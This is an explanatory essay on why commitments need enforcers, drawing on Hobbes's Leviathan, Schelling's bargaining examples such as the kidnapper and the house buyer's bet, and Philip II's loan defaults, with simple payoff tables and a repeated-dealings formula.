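# Why a promise to bind oneself needs an outside enforcer, and what happens when the promiser is the strongest party

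## What a commitment is, and why self-binding seems to need someone else

A commitment is a step taken now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive, so that whoever takes it will act as announced. Rulers who borrow money, states that sign treaties and companies that publish pledges all try to commit themselves, because others will lend or disarm only if they expect the promise to be kept even when breaking it becomes advantageous. According to an old argument in political philosophy, nobody can do this alone, because a binding promise needs an enforcer, meaning someone other than the promiser who can prevent the promise from being broken or make the promiser worse off for breaking it. If that is right, a party stronger than everyone else cannot bind itself.

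The usual illustration comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses (Odysseus in the Greek) wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, and then sail on. He seals his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he asks to be freed. When he does ask, signalling with his eyebrows because his hands are tied, Perimedes and Eurylochus add more rope while the others row (Dickinson College Commentaries, text and notes). The crew untie him when the song is out of earshot.

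In the story of Ulysses and the Sirens, usually told as one of self-binding, Ulysses relies on his crew to tie him up and refuse to release him. He contributes little more than the order and the wax. He is their captain, the one man aboard they would normally obey, and the plan works only because it makes him the weakest person on the ship while the Sirens sing. The crew need the wax in their ears because, if they could hear the Sirens, they would presumably want to stop as badly as he does and would be poor enforcers.

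### What does not count as a commitment

Suppose Ulysses had only intended to row past the Sirens. An intention is a plan in the planner's own head, so he could have dropped it without penalty when the singing began. A sailor who knew him well might have correctly forecast that he would hold his course, but a forecast doesn't take away anyone's options. Or the ship might have had a long-standing policy of never stopping at islands, which the captain could rewrite whenever he liked. An observer could use any of these to predict what Ulysses would probably do, but none of them would change what he could do or what he would lose by doing it.

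A commitment can back a threat or a promise. A threat announces a harm that will follow if the other side doesn't comply, and the target is glad if the speaker forgets it. A promise gives its recipient a claim, and only the recipient can cancel the resulting obligation, which is called release. Threats and promises share a weakness. By the time the speaker has to act, acting usually means giving something up, and the other side has often already done what the threat or promise was meant to bring about. A threat or promise is credible when others have reason to expect the speaker to carry it out anyway. The economist Thomas Schelling studied devices that can supply such a reason.

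### Hobbes on release

The classic argument against self-binding comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), his defence of absolute government. In chapter 26, Hobbes considers whether the sovereign, the person or assembly with the highest power in a state, must obey the state's own laws. He answers no. The sovereign can make and repeal laws, so it can escape any law that troubles it by repealing it. Someone who can be free whenever he likes is already free, so the sovereign is free even before the repeal. Hobbes then extends the point to everybody: "he that is bound to himself only is not bound."

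The argument relies on Hobbes's account of obligation from an earlier chapter of *Leviathan*. A covenant (his word for an agreement in which at least one side must perform later) ends only when the promiser performs or the other party forgives the debt, which returns the right the promiser gave away. An ordinary debtor cannot forgive his own debt, but someone who makes a promise to himself can, because he is also the creditor.

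Placing a law above the sovereign would not help either. A law needs a judge with the power to punish whoever breaks it, and that judge would then be the real sovereign. If the judge must also answer to a law, that law needs another judge, and Hobbes sees no end to the series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes the remaining choice as one between an infinite chain of authorities, none of them final, and a single unlimited authority held by someone other than the original sovereign.

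Kant later used a version of the argument to ask whether anyone can have duties to himself. In 1959 the American philosopher Marcus Singer put it as three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets out: a duty to someone gives that person a right, whoever has a right can give it up and release the other party, and nobody can release himself from an obligation. Together these premises rule out duties to oneself. The legal theorist John Austin reached Hobbes's conclusion by a different argument, that all law is a sovereign's command and nobody can command himself except as a figure of speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* describes this view as at least superficially plausible for Britain, where many regard Parliament as supreme and without constitutional limits.

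The political philosopher G. A. Cohen replied to Hobbes that a lawmaker who passes a law covering everyone is bound by it until he repeals it, since being able to free himself is different from being free. This seems right as far as it goes, and it has some practical importance, because repeal often takes time and other people can see it happening. But it offers rather little to anyone who has to rely on the law. Daniel Muñoz, one of the philosophers who revived the subject, illustrates the difficulty with a ban on littering. The ban may give the sovereign no reason not to litter, but it does give a reason not to litter *without first changing the law*.

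The harder the change is, the more protection that gives. Paul Schofield compares a person with duties to himself to a detainee who holds the keys to his own handcuffs. Schaab gives two replies in *Binding Oneself*. First, the keys may not work, because releasing oneself can be a demanding act that fails if it comes from a passing impulse rather than considered judgment. Second, even a detainee with working keys is under some restraint, though less than one without them. Schaab is writing about personal morality, but the idea also applies to governments. A government that cannot give up the power to release itself might still make that power harder to use.

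Hobbes gives an example of a sovereign that tried to bind itself. The people of Athens made it a capital crime to propose renewing the war for the island of Salamis. The assembly could still repeal the ban, but anyone who started the process risked death. The statesman Solon got around the ban by spreading word that he had gone mad and then reciting the proposal to the crowd in verse. He needed this pretense because the ban had real force. But that force came from the Athenians' willingness to execute whoever spoke up, and they listened to Solon instead.

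### Three claims that run together

*Leviathan* contains three separate claims about why promises fail, and a promise may be vulnerable to only one of them, so the line about binding and release does not settle the whole matter.

The release claim, that anyone can waive a promise made to himself, is a conceptual claim about what a person owes. It applies only where the promiser and the recipient are the same person, so it does not cover a king who borrows from a foreign banker, since only the banker can cancel that debt. The claim also has little bearing on what a person actually does. Ulysses owed his resolution to nobody else and waived it by signalling with his eyebrows, but he stayed tied to the mast.

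The incentive claim is that without a penalty, people gain by breaking their promises. Hobbes writes that bonds draw their strength "from fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture", and that nothing is easier to break than a man's word. He allows for one other motive, pride in appearing not to need to break it, but considers this too rare to count on, above all in people who pursue wealth or command. A promise can still be binding when the promiser has no incentive to keep it. Hobbes holds that a prisoner who has promised his captor a ransom, and whom the captor trusts to pay it, is obliged to pay even where no state exists, though he may not do so. Scholars disagree about how far Hobbes separated obligation from incentive. Worsnip, in *Hobbes and normative egoism*, reads him as holding that people make covenants purely out of self-interest, but that a covenant, once made, can oblige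 them to act against that interest. If Worsnip is right, Hobbes's worry about incentives is about whether people will keep their covenants and doesn't affect whether they are obliged to.

Another claim is that a penalty exists only if someone has the power to impose it. Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words," and inside a state the sovereign has the power to enforce them.

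The release claim alone would not free a king from promises to his subjects, because those are promises to other people. Hobbes therefore denies that the king makes any such promises when he takes power. He argues that the king cannot contract with the people as a body, because they are not one body until they have a sovereign. Separate contracts with each subject would be void once he became sovereign, because the subjects have authorized everything he does, including anything they might call a breach. And if a subject did allege a breach, no judge could decide the case, so it would return "to the sword again". The authorization argument has persuaded few people who did not already want an absolute monarch. The argument about the missing judge, which repeats the power claim, is harder to dismiss. Even a reader who rejects everything Hobbes believed about obligation still has to explain who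 would enforce the king's promises.

### The punishment test

Hobbes also says how large a penalty has to be. It must be "greater than the benefit" that people expect from breaking their covenant. That is nearly a formula, and it lacks only the chance that the penalty will actually arrive. Write G for what the promiser gains by breaking the pledge, F for the size of the penalty, and p for the probability of suffering it. Keeping the pledge gains nothing extra. Breaking it brings G and an expected loss of p × F. The pledge therefore holds if

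p × F ≥ G.

A prince might promise a trading town not to seize its customs revenue, worth 100,000 crowns. If he seizes it, the town and three of its neighbours may close their ports to him, which would cost him 300,000. He thinks there is a 50% chance that all four will do so. His expected loss is therefore 150,000, more than the revenue is worth, so he leaves it alone.

If he grows stronger by building a harbour of his own and hiring more soldiers, the same blockade hurts him less each year.

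| Cost of the blockade to the prince (F) | Chance of it (p) | Expected loss (p × F) | Gain from seizure (G) | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | ½ | 150,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
| 200,000 | ½ | 100,000 | 100,000 | Just |
| 120,000 | ½ | 60,000 | 100,000 | No |
| 0 | ½ | 0 | 100,000 | No |

If a blockade would cost the prince 120,000, the towns could still rescue his promise by becoming more reliable allies. Raising the chance of a blockade to five in six would bring his expected loss back to 100,000. Once a blockade costs him less than 100,000, unity no longer helps, because even a certain blockade would leave his expected loss too low. If it costs him nothing, the threat of a blockade gives the towns no reason to believe his promise, however sincere he is when he makes it.

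The test is crude because it assumes that the prince calculates his gains and losses calmly and can put a number on his neighbours' courage. But it can cover more than blockades. F should include the loans and trade he would lose in later years, and pride or a bad conscience can be deducted from G. The chance p also depends on the others knowing who broke the promise. Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, argues that Hobbes himself noticed, while writing *Leviathan*, that self-interest gives people a reason to keep contracts only where those who break them can be publicly identified. A prince who can seize the revenue in secret, or blame pirates, therefore lowers p without adding to his military strength.

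### Stronger than whom?

The towns' trouble began when the prince became stronger than four of them together. If eight had been ready to close their ports, he might have been back in the first row of the table. A promiser's strength is relative to whoever might join forces against him, and Hobbes starts his account of human conflict from that point. He observes that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Hobbes sets no fixed number for how many must join, but says the group is large enough when the enemy it fears no longer finds the odds good enough to attack.

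A coalition needs agreement as well as numbers. Hobbes adds that people who each follow their own judgment about how to use their strength get in one another's way, and that a very few who agree can beat them. The strongest actor is therefore best defined as a party that no other party, and no coalition likely to form, can punish enough to change its choice. Whether a party fits this definition depends largely on which coalitions are likely to form. It can also depend on the promise. For example, facing even odds of a blockade that would cost him 120,000 crowns, the prince would break his promise if 100,000 crowns of revenue were at stake and keep it if only 50,000 were.

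Hobbes has a character he calls the Fool ask why anyone should keep a covenant if breaking it would bring him so much power that other people could no longer hurt him. Hobbes replies that nobody can count on his own strength alone to keep him safe, so everyone needs confederates, and a known promise-breaker can find and keep them only if they misjudge him. This is a good reply for most people in most situations, but it depends entirely on the need for confederates, so it doesn't apply to someone who no longer needs them.

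Hobbes's own evidence suggests that kings rarely got that far. He writes that they sometimes gave up part of their power to win a throne, hoping to take it back when convenient, and then found that foreign states would support whoever held them to their word. William the Conqueror swore not to infringe the liberty of the Church, and when Henry II later came into conflict with Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, the Pope took Becket's side. William Rufus bought the barons' help with the succession by increasing their power, and the French later backed the barons in their rebellion against King John. Hobbes lists these episodes among the diseases of a state, but for the people who received the promises, they were cases of enforcement. They happened because each king, though supreme at home, faced other powers abroad.

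The Ulysses story also suggests that an object may sometimes serve as the enforcer, although someone still has to put it in place and leave it alone. Once the knots are tight and out of his reach, it hardly matters that Ulysses is stronger than any of his men, so long as nobody cuts the rope. The question to ask about any pledge is therefore who or what deters or prevents the promiser from breaking it, and whether this depends on the promiser being weaker than someone.

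## Schelling's kidnapper: how threats and promises become believable

Sometimes the weaker party is the one who most needs an enforcer. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but nothing will hold the prisoner to it once he is free. Both men may search desperately for a way to make the promise binding and fail to find one. The example first appeared in Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the book's second chapter.

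The story can be modeled as a game with two moves. The kidnapper moves first and either kills the victim or frees him. A freed victim then either stays silent or goes to the police. Schelling gives no figures, but suppose each man scores the outcomes from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

| Outcome | Kidnapper | Victim | Victim, if the kidnapper knows a damaging secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidnapper kills the victim | 4 | 0 | 0 |
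| Kidnapper frees him, victim stays silent | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Kidnapper frees him, victim informs | 0 | 10 | 6 |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. A freed victim with no secret gets 8 from silence and 10 from informing, so he informs. The kidnapper can foresee this, so he expects 0 from freeing the victim and 4 from killing him, and he kills him. Both men would have done better if the victim had gone free and kept quiet. The victim's promise may have been sincere, but that helps him only if the kidnapper can see it. With these numbers, freeing the victim is worth the risk only if the kidnapper believes the chance of silence is at least 40%.

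Schelling's solution is for the victim to give the kidnapper material for blackmail. If the victim has done something he needs to hide, he can confess it. If he hasn't, he can do such a thing in front of the kidnapper. In the last column, exposure takes 4 points from the victim, so he ends with 6 if he informs and 8 if he stays silent. He therefore stays silent, and the kidnapper, expecting this, lets him go. By Hobbes's punishment test, the secret is large enough if the victim thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the kidnapper would reveal it, since informing gains him 2 points and exposure loses him 4. That chance is probably high, because a kidnapper who is already in prison has little to lose by talking.

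Giving someone a hold of this kind can leave a person badly exposed. Schelling mentions John Collier's short story "Wet Saturday", in which a man stumbles on a murder and the people responsible force him at gunpoint to leave his fingerprints and other evidence against himself, so that the police will charge him if they find the body. In Schelling's view, he should have insisted on evidence that incriminated the real murderer too, so that the murderer also had a reason to keep quiet.

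### The right to be sued

Textbooks list two legal privileges of corporations, the right to sue and the "right" to be sued. Schelling treats the second as a real privilege, because a company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money or signing contracts. The right is a disadvantage to the company if it is sued, but a lender has to hand over the money before being repaid, and might refuse to lend if it couldn't sue.

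Anyone who cannot be punished has the kidnap victim's problem in a milder form. Schelling gives the example of a contractor with no assets, working where the law does not imprison debtors. He could not pay damages if he lost a lawsuit, so a customer has little reason to trust his promise to finish the job, and he may not get the work.

Courts solve this problem for most companies, but Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, points out that we still have to explain what commits the state's own officials to punishing people who break contracts and leaving everyone else alone. Hobbes's problem of the missing judge therefore applies to those officials too.

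### The house buyer's bet

The kidnap victim binds himself to make a promise believable, but people can also bind themselves to gain an advantage over an opponent. Schelling's paradox is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." As Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he thought of it as a graduate student while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, though not the book itself. He then spent five years on the Marshall Plan and other foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he saw it continually. According to Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, foreign-aid negotiations did more to prompt the 1956 essay than the struggle with the Soviet Union did.

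The main example in the essay is a man buying a house. It is worth $20,000 to him, but he wants to pay $16,000, which the seller would accept if he had to. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so he has no reason to believe that $16,000 is a final offer. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, he knows the buyer would walk away rather than pay more than $16,000, so he must accept that price or keep the house.

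A forfeit of $3,000 would be too small, because the buyer would still be willing to pay almost $17,000 and the seller could hold out for that. To rule out every price above $16,000, the forfeit has to be at least $4,000, the difference between what the buyer wants to pay and what the house is worth to him. The buyer also has to make the bet before the seller commits himself. If the seller has already bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, neither will give way and there will be no sale.

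Schelling also explains how the bet can fail. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, while threatening to sell for $16,000 if he refuses. The third party collects nothing if the house sells at that price, so even $200 is better than holding out. Once he has released the buyer, any price between $16,000 and $20,000 is possible again. Unlike the value of a burnt house, the $5,000 would pass from one person to another rather than be lost, and people can renegotiate who pays whom. Schelling concludes that most contractual commitments just move the negotiation to the third party, in the hope that he will be harder to reach or less willing to give way.

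That hope is sometimes reasonable. A third party on the other side of the world is expensive to visit, and a buyer who bets with fifty people forces the seller to find and pay all fifty. Schelling also imagines firms that specialize in holding such contracts and would lose their business if they ever renegotiated one. But someone who relies on a contract with a third party still needs to ask what that party would accept to cancel it. In Hobbes's terms, the buyer can no longer release himself, but the third party can release him and may be willing to do so for a price.

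### Agents, reputations and burnt bridges

A buyer who cannot find anyone to bet with might send an agent. Suppose a board of directors authorizes its agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board cannot meet again for several months. The seller cannot argue the price higher because the agent has no power to agree to more. Schelling saw American negotiators gain the same advantage when Congress had fixed their position by law and would not return in time to change it. The device depends on the board or Congress staying out of reach, since a board that could meet by telephone that afternoon could raise the limit.

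An agent may also have different motives from the person who hired him. An insurance company's threat to go to court is more believable than a private driver's, because the company has to consider its reputation in future accidents. Schelling also gives the example of using thugs and sadists to collect extortion money, since they would carry out a threat after a victim refused to pay, when their employer might hesitate.

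The buyer could also pledge his reputation. If he announces that he never pays more than $16,000 and would be humiliated by paying more, the seller may believe him. For this to work, people whose opinion matters to him have to learn both what he said and what he finally paid. A union that bargains with many employers can argue that a concession to one would weaken its position with the others, an argument that isn't available to a company with one plant and one union.

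The audience can be the other party. In Myerson's two-round example, a player can raise his first-round payoff from 30 to 50 by betraying a friendly partner. In the second round, each player gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If both players expect a first-round betrayal to make them both aggressive in the second, the traitor gains 20 and then loses 30, so he has no reason to betray. The punishment is believable because the injured partner wants to carry it out, since staying friendly towards an aggressive partner would earn him nothing. But a player strong enough to get 50 in the second round however his partner behaved would gain 20 from betrayal and lose nothing afterwards.

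A commitment that rests on having no retreat, like a burnt bridge, seems by contrast to need no outside enforcer. *T. Shelling. Strategies of Commitment and Other Essays* (Fileva, 2012), a review of Schelling's 2006 collection, quotes his favourite ancient example. Xenophon, pursued by the Persians, had halted at an impassable ravine, and one of his generals was alarmed that they could not escape. Xenophon replied that the position was a good one because it would teach his men that only victory could save them. Nobody had to threaten the soldiers with punishment for running away, because the ravine blocked their retreat.

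Schelling applies the same logic to driving. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other driver sees this, the other has to give way. Lawyers call the last opportunity to prevent an accident the "last clear chance", and Schelling describes commitment as a way of leaving that chance with one's opponent. A doomsday machine, which would retaliate automatically, is the extreme case. Such commitments work only if the opponent knows about them, so a driver who speeds up in thick fog only makes a crash more likely.

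### Holding people to private resolutions

In the 1970s Schelling joined a National Academy of Sciences committee on substance abuse and habitual behaviour, and began to notice that people trying to quit smoking or drinking treated themselves much as they might an opponent. They kept no alcohol in the house, or asked friends not to return their car keys. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, asks whether the law could help them, and finds that it mostly does not.

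Schelling's example is a weight-loss camp, which he calls a "fat farm". An American can check in and ask the managers to keep him there until he is thin, but they have no legal right to hold him when he asks to leave. He can agree to pay them only if they succeed in keeping him, but he cannot sue them later for letting him go. Schelling sums up the legal position as "One may not contract with himself." Hobbes made the same point about a sovereign's power to release himself.

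Joining the army is a way round the rule, because an enforcer needs a reason to act as well as the power to do so, and the army has both. A man who thinks he needs discipline can enlist, and the army will hold him to it because it wants soldiers and has its own legal claim on him. Most private resolutions involve nobody else with a reason to enforce them. A lender will complain if a borrower doesn't repay a loan, but if Schelling vows to do twenty push-ups before breakfast and stays in bed, nobody has lost anything or will call the authorities. The state could pay people to inform on him, but Schelling objects that this would make his vow resemble a criminal law.

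Schelling considers contracts that would forbid a person to release the other party from its obligation. A parachute school might have the right, and the duty, to push a frightened student out of the plane. A clinic might keep a smoker in a cell for thirty days, with inspectors to check that he is screaming only for cigarettes. But circumstances change. The smoker may learn that he is dying of something else and might as well smoke, and it is hard to design a way out of a contract that was meant not to have one.

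Schelling's greater worry is that powerful people would demand "voluntary" vows from weak ones. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered probation instead of six months in jail to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilized. If the law enforced vows of every kind, employers and parole boards could ask for them too. He ends by recommending cautious experiments but does not say the law should enforce private vows in general.

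His later advice relies less on the law. Schelling (1984), in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, advises people to set themselves clear rules with no exceptions and to require notice before any relapse. A clear rule makes cheating hard to disguise, though it doesn't by itself create a penalty. *Enforcing rules on oneself* (1985) describes an absent-minded driver who needs to run an errand on the way to work and takes an unfamiliar route so that the strange streets will keep reminding him of it. No one else is involved, and there is no penalty for forgetting.

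### Does a commitment need an enforcer?

If a promise to bind oneself always needed an outside enforcer, several of these devices could not work.

| Device | Does someone else have to enforce it? | How it can come undone |
|---|---|---|
| Secret confessed to the kidnapper | Yes, the kidnapper | He dies, or nobody believes him |
| House buyer's bet | Yes, the third party and a court | The seller pays for a release |
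| Agent with fixed instructions | Yes, whoever holds the agent to them | The board meets and changes them |
| Pledged reputation | Yes, the audience | The final price stays secret |
| Burnt bridge | No, once it has burned | Someone builds another in time |
| Unfamiliar route to work | No | The driver gets used to it |

Fileva contrasts Schelling with Hobbes on this point. She reads Schelling as saying that a commitment can be credible without a coercive power behind it, because people have many ways to give up control over their own future actions. For example, a woman who wants to show a man that she won't harm him can disarm herself in front of him. This is a fair reading of the burnt bridge, but Schelling is closer to Hobbes on promises. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he says that enforcing promises requires an authority that can punish or coerce, and a way to tell when it should do so.

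Schelling then looks for agreements that don't need such an authority. Two thieves can tear a treasure map in half, or one can carry the gun and the other the ammunition, so that neither gains by leaving the other. Two donors who have each promised the Red Cross a million dollars if the other pays can take turns giving small amounts, so that neither risks more than one instalment. Because the partners in these agreements restrain each other, the claim that only an outsider can enforce a promise goes further than Schelling did. A narrower claim still holds, that people who want to keep the power to break a promise and still be believed need somebody who can make them worse off for breaking it.

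### Why strength helps threats more than promises

Schelling distinguishes a threat, which the speaker would rather not carry out when the time comes, from a warning, which describes what he would want to do anyway. Only a threat needs a commitment to make it believable. As a state grows stronger, fighting harms it less, so many of its threats become warnings. But a threat to start a nuclear war over a small insult stays hard to believe however many missiles the state has, because carrying it out would still be a disaster for that state.

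A threat also contains a promise. The target has to believe that it will suffer if it refuses and be safe if it gives in. One of Schelling's games shows what happens when the second belief is missing. He calls the players only Row and Column, but the payoffs fit a strong state that demands a province from a weak neighbour. The weak state moves first, and the strong state's payoff comes first in each pair.

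| | Strong state holds back | Strong state attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak state refuses | 2, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Weak state gives up the province | 4, 4 | 5, 0 |

If neither side can commit itself, the weak state refuses to give up the province. It knows that the strong state would hold back after a refusal, since it gets 2 by holding back and 1 by fighting. It also knows that the strong state would take the rest after a surrender, since it gets 5 by doing so and 4 by holding back. If the strong state commits itself only to attacking after a refusal, the weak state still refuses, because it gets 1 by refusing and 0 by giving in. The weak state gives up the province only if the strong state can also promise to hold back after a surrender, and each side then gets 4.

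Now suppose the strong state becomes so much stronger that attacking after a refusal is worth 3 to it instead of 1. It no longer needs any commitment to make the threat believable, since it would rather attack than hold back. But surrender still brings the weak state 0, so it refuses, and the strong state goes to war and gets 3. It would have gotten 4 if its promise of restraint had been believable. Greater strength may make that promise even harder to believe, because the strong state could gain more from a second attack and others could do less to punish it.

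Schelling saw this problem in nuclear strategy. If one country becomes too capable of destroying another's weapons by surprise, the other may strike first to avoid losing them. He suggests that a nation on the verge of acquiring an "absolutely potent" surprise weapon may have reason to renounce it, so that a frightened enemy doesn't attack while it still can. He adds "if there is any possible way to do so", and finding a way is most of the difficulty. The woman who disarms herself is believable because she has thrown away what made her dangerous. A country that did the same would no longer be the stronger one, and if it kept the factories and the engineers, its rivals might expect it to rearm.

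A strong party that won't disarm can make its promise believable by handing over something it values. Schelling imagines a gunman with six bullets holding up twenty men. They can overpower him if six of them are willing to die, and they may be able to make him surrender without a shot if he believes they will attack. But he also has to believe they will spare him afterwards. If they have no way to stop themselves from identifying him later, they may have to let him take one of them hostage. The twenty are in something like the kidnap victim's position, although they are the stronger side.

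Rulers once exchanged hostages for similar reasons, and Schelling half-seriously proposed sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia to guarantee that the United States would never launch a surprise attack. Even that might not have fully reassured the Russians, because a hostage reassures only people who know how much the sender would mind losing it. Schelling observes that a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to calm his enemy's fear that he dislikes her.

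## Philip II's loans: promises kept for the sake of future dealings

A ruler who hands over no hostages may still keep a promise because he wants to go on dealing with the people he made it to. Philip II, who ruled Spain from 1556 to 1598, is a hard test of this idea because he led the dominant power in Europe and no court could make him pay a debt. He stopped paying his bankers in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596, and found lenders again each time.

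Drelichman and Voth's *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* studies more than 400 of Philip II's loan contracts. He needed the loans because his expenses and his income rarely came at the same time. He was at war for almost his whole reign, and silver from the Americas made up 40% of the Crown's revenue in some years and almost none in others. He could sell long-term bonds, but only against taxes that the Cortes, the assembly of the Castilian cities, had approved for the purpose, and getting that approval took time. For quick money he used *asientos*, short-term loans from bankers, most of them Genoese. The bankers could also deliver money wherever his armies were, and 62% of what he borrowed went outside Castile, the kingdom that supplied most of his revenue.

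### What the lenders lost and earned

By 1575 Philip was fighting in both Flanders and the Mediterranean, the silver fleets had done badly for three years, and the Cortes had been slow to grant higher taxes. That September he stopped paying his asientos. *The Sustainable Debts of Philip II* (Drelichman and Voth, 2010) puts the debt affected at 14.6 million ducats, or about two years' revenue. He settled late in 1577, repaying 62% on average in long-term bonds, and the bankers lent him another 5 million. In 1596 he stopped payment again, this time on 7 million ducats, about 65% of a year's revenue. That stop ended within about a year, and the lenders recovered 80%. Drelichman and Voth think that both times he was short of cash but could afford his debts in the long run.

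The Genoese provided 67% of the loans before Philip stopped payments in 1575 and 64% afterwards. The contracts therefore don't support the historian Fernand Braudel's view that Philip ruined one group of bankers after another and new ones replaced them. In *Serial defaults, serial profits*, Drelichman and Voth (2011) reconstructed the payments on each contract and estimate that lenders earned an average of 15.5% a year after the losses of 1575 and 1596. The rate agreed in the contracts was 19.7%, and long-term bonds paid 7.14%. Only five of the 60 lending families lost money, about 75,000 ducats in total.

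The brothers Pedro and Francisco de Maluenda, for example, agreed in July 1595 to deliver 349,464 ducats in Lisbon in thirteen instalments. The king was due to make his last repayment when the treasure fleet arrived in 1596, but he stopped payments that October. The brothers lost about 5% on the contract instead of gaining 12.5% a year. Over the whole period, however, they lent him more than 4.3 million ducats and earned 20.6% a year, so one bad contract gave them little reason to stop lending to him.

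These estimates treat the bankers as if they had lent their own money, but many had sold shares in their loans to other people, and in 1575 only four had more than 100,000 ducats of their own at risk. Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley (2014), in *Extorting tax grants from the Cortes*, found many petitions from Castilians who could not get their deposits back from Genoese bankers during the stop. The king's relationship with his bankers survived partly because these investors and depositors bore some of the burden.

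Philip also kept a looser promise than the written one. In *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck treat sovereign debt as if it had an unwritten clause allowing the sovereign to pay less in visibly bad times, and they call such a default excusable. Philip's defaults fit this description fairly well. His revenue had been below trend for several years before each one, he always repaid part of the debt, and he settled once the shock had passed. The bankers charged him a high rate in ordinary years and accepted less in bad ones, somewhat as an insurer does.

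### Why nobody undercut the Genoese

A king who defaults on one banker can try to borrow from another. Genoese bankers made this difficult by lending together. Joint loans linked 27 families, who provided 72% of the money, and bankers often held one another's collateral or collected one another's debts. In 1569 Lucian Centurion and Agustin Spinola lent Philip 80,000 ducats, and half of the repayment was to come through other bankers. If the Spinola family had later made a separate deal with Philip, those bankers could have kept the money.

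The king's representatives tried to split the group anyway. During the 1575 stop they offered Lorenzo Spinola and Nicolao de Grimaldo better terms on their old loans in return for new ones, but the talks failed. In 1596 Ambrosio Spinola negotiated on behalf of other bankers while discussing a private deal for himself, but he got the same terms as everyone else.

The Fuggers, an Augsburg banking family, were outside the Genoese group. Philip exempted them from the 1575 payment stop because he needed them to move money to Flanders. Their agent in Spain suggested lending Philip more to pay the troops, but in September 1576 Hans Fugger wrote to his brother Marx that the agent had to be stopped. Hans feared that the Spaniards would "suck us dry" and then add the Fuggers to the payment stop the first time they refused a demand. The family kept transferring money but made no new loans until 1580.

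Drelichman and Voth explain the letter by the size of the king's needs. The Fuggers could not meet them alone, so he would eventually have to settle with the Genoese, and would then have little reason to repay the Fuggers. Economists call this "cheat the cheater". A lender who helps a defaulter get round his old creditors can expect him to default again. The letter is good evidence of what one outside family thought, but no similar letter shows what the Genoese were thinking. Drelichman and Voth infer that the same fear, along with their ties to one another, kept any of the Genoese from helping the king get round the rest.

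Historians disagree about how much the lending ban achieved. James Conklin argued in 1998 that the Genoese put more pressure on the Crown by refusing to transfer money to Flanders, where Spanish troops mutinied and sacked Antwerp in 1576. Drelichman and Voth reply that German and Spanish bankers made the transfers instead. Including coin that the Crown shipped itself, about 1.25 million ducats a year reached Flanders during the stop, compared with 1.1 million a year in the four years before it. They blame the sack on the death of the Spanish governor, which left nobody with the authority to end the mutiny.

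Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley doubt that Philip's quarrel was with the bankers. On their account, he let credit freeze across Castile, so that trade fairs stopped and banks failed, until the cities agreed to pay more tax. The Cortes doubled their commitment in November 1577, and within weeks he signed an agreement with the bankers whose terms had been ready since the spring. If they are right, the ban did less to make him settle than Drelichman and Voth believe. But once he had the cities' money, he still needed a reason to pay the bankers anything, and the most likely one is that he expected to borrow again. His war costs rose sharply from 1584, and he borrowed again.

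### How future dealings enforce a promise

Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, gives a general account of such arrangements. Each side decides for itself whether to continue, and stops only if it gains more by stopping now than it expects to gain by continuing. No outsider judges whether anyone has broken the agreement or imposes a penalty.

To turn this into a formula, write g for what the promiser gains, once, by breaking the promise. Write v for what each later round of dealings is worth to him, compared with having no dealings. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much the next round counts against the present one. If a breach ends the relationship for good, it costs him

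δv + δ²v + δ³v + …

Call this sum S. Everything after the first term is δ times the whole sum, so S = δv + δS, which gives S = δv/(1−δ). He therefore keeps the promise if

g ≤ δv/(1−δ).

This is Hobbes's punishment test with lost business as the penalty. Suppose a king could gain 10 by refusing to repay.

| Case | Gain from breaking (g) | Value of each later round (v) | Discount factor (δ) | Value of the future | Does he repay? |
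|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 0.9 | 18 | Yes |
| Later rounds are worth less | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | No |
| The future counts for less | 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 8 | No |

With δ at 0.9, he repays as long as each later round is worth at least about 1.1. With v at 2, he repays as long as δ is at least five-sixths, or about 0.83. A small drop in δ matters a lot because it reduces the present value of every later round, especially the distant ones.

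δ falls when the king becomes less patient or when the relationship becomes more likely to end for some other reason. A king who values next year's money at 95% of this year's, and sees a 95% chance that the lending will continue, has a δ of about 0.9. If he falls ill and that chance drops to 84%, his δ falls to about 0.8 and he stops repaying, even though he is just as patient.

The formula assumes that the lenders never come back. If they stayed away for only two rounds, the starting king would lose 1.8 and then 1.6, far less than the 10 he gains. They would have to stay away for eight rounds to deter him. Philip's bankers resumed lending after about two years, but he couldn't have waited out their ban, because they refused to lend until he settled.

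The folk theorem is the best-known general result about repeated dealings. It applies when a game goes on indefinitely, everyone can see what the others have done, and the players are patient enough. Under fairly mild technical conditions, almost any pattern of play can last if it gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could hold him to. Each player keeps to the pattern because the others threaten to hold him to that payoff if he deviates.

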